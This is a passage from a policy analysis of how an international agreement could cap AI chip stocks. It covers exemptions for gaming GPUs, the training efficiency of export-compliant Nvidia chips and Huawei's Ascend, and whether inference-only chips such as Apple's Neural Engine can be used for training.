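High prices would do less to discourage a party that had reached its limit on chips. It couldn't add H100s at any price, so it might buy exempt consumer GPUs even if they were poor value.

The speed gap has also grown faster than IAPS expected, at least in peak specifications. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090. Nvidia's B300 has about nine times the TPP of an RTX 5090, or six times if only 8-bit arithmetic counts. The comparison with IAPS's forecast is inexact, because IAPS estimated training speed rather than peak arithmetic and the B300 has two large processor dies. But it suggests that a gaming card's weight should be based on its own specifications rather than set at a fixed fraction of the newest data-center chip's weight.

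Whether China would stockpile gaming cards remains largely untested. IAPS thought this would depend mainly on how many good chips China could make itself. But Chinese companies could also buy better Nvidia chips for much of the period, including the 1.3 million H20s they had ordered by early 2025. They therefore had less reason to stockpile gaming cards than they would under a ceiling that counted every data-center chip and exempted consumer GPUs.

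IAPS advised the US government to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer GPUs for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't exploit. It wanted the government to replace the marketing test eventually. Until then, it recommended that the bureau watch where the cards went and refuse the exception for any future gaming card that was highly suitable for large AI workloads. The government has kept the distinction. IAPS's reasoning applies less well to a stock ceiling, because a ceiling can also take account of how many cards someone has.

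### Gaming cards in AI work

Researchers have shown that gaming cards can train language models reasonably efficiently on a small scale. *MEPipe* (2025), a paper from Tsinghua University, describes a way to train Meta's Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s. The main obstacles are the cards' small memories and slow links. The researchers gave each card a few of the model's layers and divided each text into slices, so that each card stored fewer intermediate results at once. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the cards reached 35 percent of their peak arithmetic speed, close to the 40 percent typical of large runs on data-center chips. The researchers calculated that the system was 2.5 times as cost-effective as a cluster of A100s.

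Larger models would be harder to train on gaming cards. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples fits on 14 H100s for training but would need 47 RTX 4090s. The more cards share a copy of the model, the more data they must exchange through slow connections. IAPS reviewed the research, interviewed specialists in distributed computing, and judged that a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome the practical problems. Gaming cards would then have only somewhat lower throughput than data-center GPUs, mainly because their arithmetic and memory are slower.

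Chinese workshops have dealt with some of the hardware problems. IAPS cited news reports of workshops that added memory to gaming cards or rebuilt them to fit in servers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops that salvage chips from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. The best-known product is an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. Twenty-four of these cards would be enough to hold the 70-billion-parameter model for training.

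*RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a leaked video that appears to show one such workshop turning RTX 5090s into thinner cards for servers. Many retail 5090s are three or more slots wide and blow hot air into the computer's case. The rebuilt cards are two slots wide and have a blower fan, which pushes the air out of the back, so more of them fit in one machine.

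The evidence of bulk buying is weaker. Companies that build AI servers were reportedly buying RTX 5090s by the pallet in September 2026, but Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, warned that the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. Nvidia's driver license has prohibited using its gaming cards in data centers since 2017, so if the story is true, the license isn't stopping these buyers.

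In October, a rumor spread that Nvidia would stop making the RTX 5090 and save its silicon for professional AI cards (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*). Nvidia reportedly denied it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*). Even if the rumor is false, it points to a weakness in the marketing test, because Nvidia can put the same silicon in either product.

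Patrizio (2026) calls the gaming GPU almost equal to its data-center counterpart except in memory, in *Can Nvidia’s GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?* That overstates the similarity, since a 5090 has less than half an H100's TPP and little more than half its memory bandwidth. The news reports are decent evidence that people use gaming cards for AI, but not that anyone trains large models on them. The buyers may be running already trained models or generating answers for reinforcement learning, and memory shortages could explain part of the price increase.

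### Counting cards in people's homes

A recent attempt to track gaming cards in the United States shows how hard it would be to count them. Around the end of September 2026, the computer chain Micro Center began asking people who bought an RTX 5090 to show photo ID and sign a promise that the card wouldn't leave the country. On the form, buyers give their name, address and phone number, and say where and how they will use the card. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says the paperwork follows federal guidance but doesn't appear to be mandatory.

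Buyers give up some privacy, and the government gets little in return. According to WinFuture, the form doesn't record the card's serial number, so an official who found a smuggled card in China couldn't trace it to the person who signed for it. TechSpot asks what would happen if the buyer sold the card years later or a thief took it abroad. Some customers say Micro Center refuses to sell a 5090 to anyone who has bought one before, but a buyer could go to another chain or send a friend.

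An accurate register of consumer GPUs would have to list the serial number of every card and record every second-hand sale, gift, theft and disposal. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year. Under an international agreement, a rival government would also want to check the register, and for household cards that could mean sending foreign inspectors into people's homes.

Even an accurate count of consumer GPUs would be misleading, because nobody could easily gather a country's gaming PCs to train a model. About 400,000 gaming PCs with RTX 5070s have as much TPP as 50,000 H100s, so a mid-sized country could reach its ceiling with gaming PCs alone. Negotiators could raise the ceiling to allow for these PCs, but a country with few gamers could then use the increase for H100s.

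Drafters still have to decide which computers are ordinary enough to exempt. This question came up in an online discussion of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The text had compared H100s with the main processors in consumer computers. A critic replied that it should have compared them with gaming GPUs, because the prohibition would affect those first, and doubted that H100s were thousands of times better than gaming GPUs.

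One contributor to the text agreed that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer GPU was probably less than tenfold, and expected powerful desktop GPUs sold for AI to count as AI chips under the treaty. But the contributor still thought the comparison with ordinary computers was useful for judging how burdensome the treaty would be, because banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, while banning laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. The contributor guessed that an H100 was between 3 and 300 times as good as most laptops at AI tasks, and knew of no good study that covered a wide range of consumer hardware.

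The critic was right about gaming cards, since an H100 has only 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090. The contributor's wide range for laptops also matters for how an exemption is worded. *Article II* can cover repurposed hardware, so laptops might count toward its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. An office would reach that limit with 4,800 laptops if an H100 equals 300 of them, but with only 48 if it equals three.

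### Three ways to write the exemption

An exemption could depend on how the maker markets a chip, on the chip's specifications, or on how much hardware someone holds in one place. The table applies each rule to a gaming café with 100 PCs, a university laboratory with 64 cards in its servers, and a warehouse with 50,000 cards. The specification rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800, as in US law. The quantity rule exempts sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents.

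| Holding | H100-equivalents by TPP | Exempt by marketing? | Exempt by specification? | Exempt by quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café, 100 RTX 5070s | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory, 64 RTX 4090s | 21 | Yes | No | No |
| Warehouse, 50,000 RTX 5090s | 21,200 | Yes | No | No |
| Warehouse, 50,000 RTX 5090Ds | 15,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The marketing rule is the easiest to apply, and it exempts the café and the laboratory. But it also exempts a warehouse with more than 40 percent of the arithmetic speed that the 50,000-chip ceiling allows. If the warehouse's RTX 5090s ran as efficiently as the cards in the Tsinghua experiment, and kept running totals at 32 bits, they would take about three days to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations for a single run. A cluster this large would probably be less efficient, but even at half that efficiency, it would reach the limit in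 less than a week. Drafters could limit the exemption to gaming cards used in personal computers, but inspectors would then have to check how owners were using their cards.

The specification rule counts the warehouse of RTX 5090s but would exempt it if it held 5090Ds, which Nvidia has already sold. Lowering the threshold would include the 5090D but also many more gamers' cards. Even with a threshold of 4,800, the rule counts a single RTX 5090 in someone's home, so inspectors would need the household register that the exemption was meant to avoid. A limit on memory capacity wouldn't work much better, because workshops can add memory after the card leaves the factory.

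The quantity rule gives the most sensible results. It exempts the café and every home with a gaming PC, and it counts the warehouse's cards whichever version they are. The laboratory would have to report its cards, which would use up 21 of its country's 50,000 H100-equivalents. A café that upgraded to RTX 5090s would reach 42 H100-equivalents and have to report them too. This would be a nuisance for the café, but it is a business with an address, so inspectors could count its PCs without entering anyone's home.

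An owner can get around a quantity rule by dividing a large holding. Someone with 50,000 RTX 5090s could spread them across 1,352 sites, with at most 37 at each, and remain exempt everywhere. In one warehouse, the cards would draw about 29 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a facility, but a site with 37 cards would draw only about 21 kilowatts. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may be able to network many smaller sites for one training run, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

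Splitting the cards would be expensive and slow training, but a government that wanted to cheat might accept that. The agreement should therefore add together everything one owner controls, including through subsidiaries, and cap the total each country can hold in exempt business sites. Owners could still hide behind shell companies, so inspectors would also need sales records for large orders. Those records would cover distributors and bulk buyers, not people who buy one card.

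A quantity rule also needs a minimum speed for each chip, so that an office full of laptops doesn't count as a cluster. Chipmakers could exploit this threshold too, but a low minimum would make that much less attractive. With a minimum TPP of 500, a party would need at least 32 uncounted chips to match one H100, and about 1.6 million to match 50,000 H100s. It would also need the servers, power and links to make them work together.

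## How well export-compliant data-center GPUs train large models

Published accounts of training runs suggest that chips cut down for export can still train large models, so discounting them heavily in a limit on chip stocks could be risky. DeepSeek trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The evidence is weaker for the H20, which has less than half the H100's arithmetic speed, because few developers say exactly which chips they used.

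The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It is the number of operations that a model's training requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at full rated speed during the training run. The 40 percent in the earlier examples is an MFU.

### Slower links: the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours over 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. These totals leave out earlier research and trial runs, so they understate the cost of the whole project,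 but not the efficiency of the final run.

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the 37 billion parameters in use, pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Each H800 therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, which is 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and the average is 17 percent of that peak.

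Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a benchmark of the same model on 1,024 unrestricted H100s, which reached 368 trillion operations per second each, also at 8 bits. DeepSeek's H800s were 7 percent slower. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's benchmark forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts and the calculation for DeepSeek omits part of the arithmetic. Still, the small gap makes it unlikely that the H800's slower links greatly reduced training speed.

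The penalty was small because DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to avoid it. The experts in such a model sit on different chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another. Without countermeasures, this communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers wrote a schedule that moves data for one part of a batch while the chip computes another. They also sent each token to at most four servers, because links between servers carried only 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for links inside a server. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to handle communication, so the slow links still reduced the arithmetic capacity available for the model.

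Another difficulty came from a limitation that the H800 shares with the H100, not from export limits. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H800 stores running totals with only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers fixed this by regularly moving partial totals to other units on the chip.

Chip-hours alone can be a very misleading measure of how well a chip trains models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times the H800-hours DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, for a model that performed no better. DeepSeek saved chip-hours mostly by designing a model that needed less arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't show that the H800 is the better chip. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than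 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's. The chips in both runs averaged around 340 trillion operations per second, although Meta trained mainly at 16-bit precision.

Someone drafting a limit can conclude that slow links between chips don't alone justify counting a chip for much less. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s, which kept the H100's full arithmetic speed, so it doesn't show how well chips with reduced arithmetic speed train large models.

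### Less arithmetic: the H20 and similar chips

The best-known claim about large-scale training on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. The model has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited it as evidence that Tencent had built an illegal supercomputer. The institute states in its summary that Tencent trained the model on H20s, but in its detailed analysis it writes only that Tencent "may have used" them. It relied on Tencent's code repository and an outside analysis, and it acknowledged that the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with a small amount of further training.

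The copy of Tencent's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes "Tested on H20" under the hardware requirements for fine-tuning but doesn't connect H20s to pre-training. Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, the official model page on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists no training hardware.

Tencent also had H800s, which it was using by March 2023, and its instructions for running the finished model specify 16 H800s or H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that training the model took 3.5 × 10^24 operations. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 2,048 H800s could have performed them in 57 days. The institute calculated that 2,700 H20s, the most that US supercomputer rules allowed in one cluster, would have needed four to nine months, and it thought nine more realistic. It inferred that Tencent must have had a larger H20 cluster, but this follows only if Tencent trained the model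 on H20s.

The fine-tuning instructions are still useful evidence that 32 H20s are enough to adjust all of the model's parameters, with some of the data structures used in training moved to the servers' ordinary memory. Together, those chips equal 4.8 H100s in arithmetic speed. A party could therefore modify a very large model, though slowly, with hardware that counts for very little under a TPP-based ceiling.

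*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, compares the cost of training on different hardware. Ant Group pre-trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 28.8 billion of its 290 billion parameters per token, on 9 trillion tokens with five kinds of hardware. The paper estimates that each trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on the fastest device and 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system", a saving of 20 percent.

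The researchers call the devices A to E instead of naming them. D has the arithmetic speed and memory of an H100 or H800, and E closely matches the H20. They don't specify which devices made up the cheaper system, but each device's hourly price can be used to calculate how many chip-hours the system would have needed if it had contained only that device.

| Device | Peak, trillion operations per second | Yuan per hour | Chip-hours per trillion tokens | Devices to match one D, by peak | Devices to match one D, by chip-hours |
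|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (like the H100 or H800) | 989 | 27.5 | 231,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 370 | 7 | 726,000 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| C | 312 | 10 | 508,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| E (like the H20) | 147 | 5.64 | 901,000 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| B | 120 | 4.5 | 1,129,000 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

If the cheaper system used device E, four H20-like chips matched one H100-like chip in training, and counting H20s by peak arithmetic speed would understate their value for training by about 40 percent. If it used device A, the slower chips performed worse than expected from their peak speed. The paper lists the devices in descending order of availability, with E last, so E is less likely to have been used for most of the training.

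Ant may also have used its fast chips poorly, which would make the slower ones look stronger by comparison. Its figures imply that device D, the baseline, averaged 208 trillion operations per second, well below the 343 trillion that DeepSeek got from its H800s. It would take 6.4 of device E to match the speed DeepSeek got from one H800, almost exactly the number expected from peak speeds.

The 20 percent saving also depends on prices. Device D becomes the cheaper choice if it costs less than about 22 yuan an hour, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of only about 14.5 yuan an hour for an H800. Ant's result is good evidence that a developer can pre-train a large model on a fleet that includes slower chips, but weak evidence about how much any one of them contributes.

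Mixed fleets of chips cause their own problems. The Ling researchers report sudden jumps in the model's error, uneven loads across experts, and small rounding differences between devices that grew over a long run. To keep slow chips from holding up the rest, they had groups of chips work separately between synchronizations, which made training up to 66 percent faster in their tests.

Uncertainty about who trained which model on which chip is a practical problem for a ceiling. Developers buy whatever chips they can get, and they may use one type for pre-training, another for experiments and a third for serving customers. Even DeepSeek-V3 can't be shown to have been developed entirely on H800s. Its developers taught it to reason partly with the output of another DeepSeek model, and the chip-hours in its technical report exclude earlier experiments. Inspectors who want to base a chip's weight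 on demonstrated performance will need logs from the training run, because a press release or code repository isn't enough to establish which chips were used.

### Matching 10,000 H100s with H20s

Since no public run gives a reliable figure for H20s, the starting point has to be their specifications. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H20 performs 148 trillion. The number of H20s that match 10,000 H100s is

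10,000 × (989 ÷ 148) × (MFU of the H100s ÷ MFU of the H20s).

If both clusters reach the same MFU, the answer is about 67,000. The table compares the clusters, assuming that an H100 costs $31,000 and an H20 costs $12,000, as the Institute for Progress estimates.

| | 10,000 H100s | 67,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.8 million GB | 6.4 million GB |
| Servers with eight chips each | 1,250 | about 8,400 |
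| Rated power of the chips | 7 MW | 27 MW |
| Price of the chips | $310 million | $800 million |
| Average time between interruptions | 5 hours | 45 minutes |

At 35 percent MFU, either cluster could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three days and 10^26 in about 11 months. A TPP-based ceiling would count both as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Power would be a minor obstacle for the owner of the H20s. With servers and cooling, the site would draw perhaps 40 to 45 megawatts, compared with about 10 for the H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost $20 million to $25 million a year, far less than the extra $490 million for chips. The higher power draw would also make the site easier to find by satellite.

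The H20 network would be harder to build. A common design with three layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 chips at full speed, slightly fewer than the H20 cluster needs. The work would also be harder to divide. If the clusters train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 16 chips per copy and batches of 4 million tokens, the H100s would hold 625 copies, and each would process 6,400 tokens per step. The H20s would hold almost 4,200 copies, and each would process fewer than 1,000. A single training text is often about 4,000 tokens long, so the developer would have to use larger batches, which eventually wastes computation, or keep 625 copies and spread each over about 107 chips, which would have to exchange more data.

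The failure figures are extrapolated from Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If H20s failed at the same rate as H100s and each interruption set training back ten minutes, the H100 cluster would lose 3 percent of its time and the H20 cluster 22 percent. The developer could reduce the loss with spare servers and faster recovery, and H20s may fail less often because they run cooler.

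These problems would lower the H20s' MFU, but their high memory bandwidth and link speed relative to their arithmetic speed would raise it. An H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, against 295 for the H100, so steps that mostly move data, such as updating the parameters, take up a smaller share of its time. Its links are as fast as the H100's, which gives it nearly seven times as much link speed per unit of arithmetic.

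If the H100s reached 35 percent MFU and the H20s 50 percent, about 47,000 H20s would be enough. If the H20s reached only 25 percent, it would take about 94,000. Based on these cases, the H20's counting weight could be between 0.11 and 0.21, compared with 0.15 based on peak arithmetic throughput.

A determined government could afford any of these clusters. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025 would have been enough for 19 clusters of 67,000 chips each.

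### Hardware limits and software limits: Huawei's Ascend

A limit on AI chip stocks would have to count Huawei's Ascend 910C, even though it wasn't designed around US export thresholds. Its peak 16-bit speed is roughly three-quarters of an H100's, but training on it has shown how hard it is to separate the chip's weaknesses from its software's.

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. Industry insiders blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and poor software, problems that wouldn't all show up on a specification sheet.

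Software was a large part of the problem in a later project. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910Cs to further train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports an MFU of 11.67 percent with publicly available training code. The researchers raised MFU to 34.22 percent on the same hardware by changing how they divided the model among chips, coordinating the chips better with the servers' CPUs, and rewriting the slowest routines.

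*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports, citing the Shenzhen government, that what appears to be the same project used a cluster of 1,000 chips. The project adapted a finished model to solve planning and scheduling problems. This was a much smaller job than pre-training, but the chips did the same kinds of computation.

A discount based on the first result would have become too large. If the MFU refers to 16-bit peak speed, each chip's training speed rose from about 88 trillion to 257 trillion operations per second. Nvidia got 368 trillion from an H100 on a different DeepSeek model. Relative to that H100, a fair weight based on training speed would have risen from 0.24 to 0.70 without any change to the chip, while a weight based on peak speed would have stayed at about 0.76.

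Other limits have more to do with the hardware. The Shenzhen researchers found that the 910C's matrix units were busy more than 90 percent of the time in ordinary matrix multiplication. But DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which relates each token to only a selection of earlier ones. During that step, the chip spent most of its time collecting scattered data, leaving its arithmetic units largely idle. Better code can reduce the waste, but the chip is better suited to regular operations like matrix multiplication.

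China Telecom's researchers reached a similar conclusion when they pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model, part of the Xing 4 series, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), they identify the chip's relative weaknesses as memory bandwidth and vector arithmetic, which handles the work outside matrix multiplication. They designed the model around these weaknesses, using 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. The chips then spent more of their time on matrix multiplication, and training ran about 10 percent faster. A new way of distributing the model's data across the cluster raised throughput by another 14.5 percent in a test on 1,024 chips.

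The cluster had the peak arithmetic of about 6,200 H100s, so Ascend chips can pre-train a large model. It is less certain whether they can train one of the best. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that, as of June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) likewise reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

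Moving even inference to a different kind of chip can take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that switched from Nvidia's software to Ascend and ran into many failures, which the researchers traced to the chip, its compiler and Huawei's software libraries rather than to their own models. A party that had to switch would lose time, but most of the fixes can be copied once someone has found them.

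### The penalty in larger training runs

The three models whose training operations can be estimated each took more than 10^24 operations to train, the limit Scher and colleagues would place on a single run. All three took far fewer than 10^26, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled models.

| Model | Developer's words on the hardware | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | "2048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs" | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
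| Hunyuan-Large | "Tested on H20" (fine-tuning only) | Estimated: 2.8 million on H800s or 19 million on H20s | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Ling-Plus | "lower-performance devices" | Estimated: 2 million to 10 million, depending on the device | 1.6 × 10^24 |

If an agreement is meant to prevent training runs of 10^24 operations, this evidence is enough to reject an exemption for export-compliant chips. A developer with a few thousand H800s can exceed that limit in weeks, and one with enough H20s could do the same at a higher cost.

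The penalty at 10^26 operations is much harder to estimate. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 37,500 H800s at DeepSeek's efficiency, or 250,000 H20s at the same MFU. About 10,400 GB300s would be enough if each ran at the 1,233 trillion operations per second reached in Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3. Counting only the chips, the H20s would need roughly seven times as much power as the GB300s. The largest cluster in the cases above was Meta's, with 16,384 H100s, and a method that works at that size may lose much of its efficiency on 250,000 chips.

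The gap also grows with each new generation. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, but matching one GB300 takes about 22 if the H20 reaches the same fraction of its peak speed as the H100 did in Nvidia's benchmark. A developer with a fixed stock of H20s therefore falls further behind the leading developers every year, although it can still train everything it could train before.

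Chinese developers say that hardware holds them back. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint on building it. Yan also said that a redesign had made M4 55 times as efficient overall as it was two months earlier. Companies have reasons to exaggerate both their shortages and their ingenuity, but Yan's claims about computing power and efficiency are compatible, because software that gets more out of a developer's existing chips can also be used on additional ones.

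## Whether chips built for inference can be used for training

The H800 and H20 are training chips that Nvidia slowed down for export. Other chips were designed for inference, and some of them would be very awkward to train on. Even so, exempting them from a limit, or discounting them more than an H20, would be risky. Engineers have trained models on hardware that seemed unable to do it, though so far only small models. Much of reinforcement learning is also inference, which these chips can do without modification.

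### Where each type of chip falls short

To train a model, a chip has to run the backward pass, update the parameters after every step, and have enough memory for about 16 bytes per parameter, instead of the two needed for inference. Inference chips differ in which of these requirements they fail to meet.

General accelerators with reduced arithmetic speed, such as the H20, can do everything an H100 can, but more slowly. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on H20s and H800s. The paper's costs and rental prices imply that one H20 trained at about 11 percent of the speed of an H800. This is somewhat below the 15 percent that its peak arithmetic speed suggests, partly because spreading the work over many H20s wastes some of their capacity.

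Memory capacity is a bigger problem for chips that keep all their memory on the die. Groq's chip has only 0.23 gigabytes, so it would take about 4,900 of them to hold the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples for training, compared with 14 H100s. An owner could cut this to about 1,200 by keeping the optimizer's records in the servers' ordinary memory, but would then have to move gradients out and new parameters in at every step. Groq's chips also run operations in an order that software fixes in advance. Training can work this way because every step repeats the same operations, but it is less clear whether the chip and its software provide the operations that the backward pass needs.

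Chips limited to low-precision integers handle gradients badly, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that precision can reliably separate training from inference. The owner of an integer-only chip could also use it for part of the training and leave the rest to other processors.

Some start-ups design chips for a single type of model. Patel and Singh list Etched and d-Matrix among those building chips for transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. This restriction does little to prevent training, because a party breaking an agreement would probably want to train a transformer. A chip with one model's parameters fixed in its circuits would be much more restrictive. Even then, if the chip accepted an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that runs alongside the fixed ones), the owner could change the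 model's behavior.

Product names are a poor guide to whether a chip can be used for training. Amazon named its Inferentia chips for inference and its Trainium chips for training, but the second Inferentia has the same type of processor core as the first Trainium. Google promoted its Ironwood TPU, released in November 2025, as a chip for inference, but customers can also train models on it. In September 2025, Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950, one for prefill and the other for both decode and training. Nvidia's main data-center GPUs do all of these jobs. A rule based on names would exempt Inferentia and count Trainium, and it would not clearly count or exempt Huawei's second chip.

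Specialized chips are also still a minority. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80 percent of AI-accelerator revenue, so most of the chips counted under a ceiling will be capable of both training and inference.

### The proposal for inference-only chips

If chipmakers produced inference-only chips, deliberately made impractical for training, an operator whose data center held only those chips could show inspectors that it wasn't training models there, without revealing what it was running. Scher and Thiergart consider this an excellent way to keep the benefits of AI under an agreement, as long as the danger comes from training models rather than running them.

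They rate the feasibility of manufacturing such chips as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years. Elsewhere in the same work, they estimate that development and testing would take two years or more, and say that mass production would then be needed because the chips wouldn't matter much until they made up a substantial share of all AI hardware.

Scher and Thiergart don't think today's specialized chips are good enough at preventing training, and they cite a 2023 blog post by Rand about training on Amazon's Inferentia. Some chips may be harder to convert because they lack the operations for the backward pass. But a capable state could approximate those operations, move them to other chips, or develop new training methods for the restricted hardware. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that making a chip that resists such an adversary may be "extremely difficult or effectively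 impossible".

They are more optimistic about domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than states, are more likely to obey the law, and employ people who might report a violation. A chip that is very inconvenient, but not impossible, to train on could therefore help a government regulate its own companies, even if a rival government would never accept it as proof.

The lead time is a problem for an international ceiling too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If inference-only chips took two years to develop and spread at the same pace, they would become common after about six years. Until then, the ceiling would have to count chips that can train. Drafters could still write an exemption for inference-only chips in advance, which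 would apply to a chip only after each party's engineers had tried and failed to train on it.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

The best-documented attempts to train on inference hardware use Apple's Neural Engine, a small processor for running AI models that the company has built into its phone and computer chips since 2017. Apple's public software doesn't let developers train language models on the engine, and two of the engine's features also look like physical barriers to training.

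Apple's Neural Engine has no built-in operation for the backward pass. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) found that Apple's compiler provides gradient operations only for the graphics processor. The study instead built the backward pass from the engine's ordinary operations. This works because passing an error back through a layer is mostly another matrix multiplication. The forward pass, backward pass and optimizer all ran on the engine. The same network reached about 91 percent accuracy on two generations of the hardware, the M1 and the M5.

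The other apparent barrier is that the engine compiles a model's parameters into each program, so they can't change while the program runs. Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, trained a language model with 110 million parameters on an M4 Max computer. At first, recompiling the programs after each step took 4.2 seconds, or 84 percent of the total time. Kumaresan then avoided recompiling by unloading the programs, replacing their parameter files on disk and reloading them. This took half a second per step and made training 3.8 times as fast overall, so 1,000 steps took 22 minutes.

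Efficiency was very low. During computation, the system averaged 0.656 trillion operations per second, or 3.5 percent of the engine's measured peak of about 19 trillion. Including the time spent reloading programs lowers the figure to about 2.2 percent. Even this overstates how well the engine handles training, because the computer's CPU calculated the gradients for the parameters and ran the optimizer. The training also didn't produce a useful language model. Kumaresan presents the result as evidence that the training process is stable, and notes that a useful model would need thousands of steps.

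At this speed, one M4 Max would need about 77,000 years to perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one run. The engine also has a TPP of about 300, below the minimum of 500 in the earlier example of a quantity rule. A party is unlikely to get around a ceiling by collecting Apple computers.

Without Apple's documentation, outsiders wrote software that got around the missing backward operation and the fixed parameters, both of which had seemed to be limits of the hardware. A government with the chipmaker's cooperation would find this much easier. Better code might also raise the low efficiency, as it did on Huawei's Ascend chips, where it tripled training speed. An agreement should therefore not treat a chip as inference-only just because its maker provides no software for training.

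### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, inference chips can contribute to training without running a backward pass at all. One cycle works roughly as follows.

1. The current model writes several attempts at each of many problems.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. The optimizer changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
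4. The updated model replaces the old one, and the next cycle begins.

Only step 3 needs hardware that can train. The chips that generate the attempts can be in a different building or country, because they send out text and receive new parameters rather than exchanging gradients.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way. A central cluster updated the model, while volunteers around the world generated the attempts on whatever GPUs they had. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new parameters to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. The central cluster didn't have to wait, because it trained on attempts from a version of the model that was two or more steps old. In smaller tests, a delay of up to four steps didn't harm the results.

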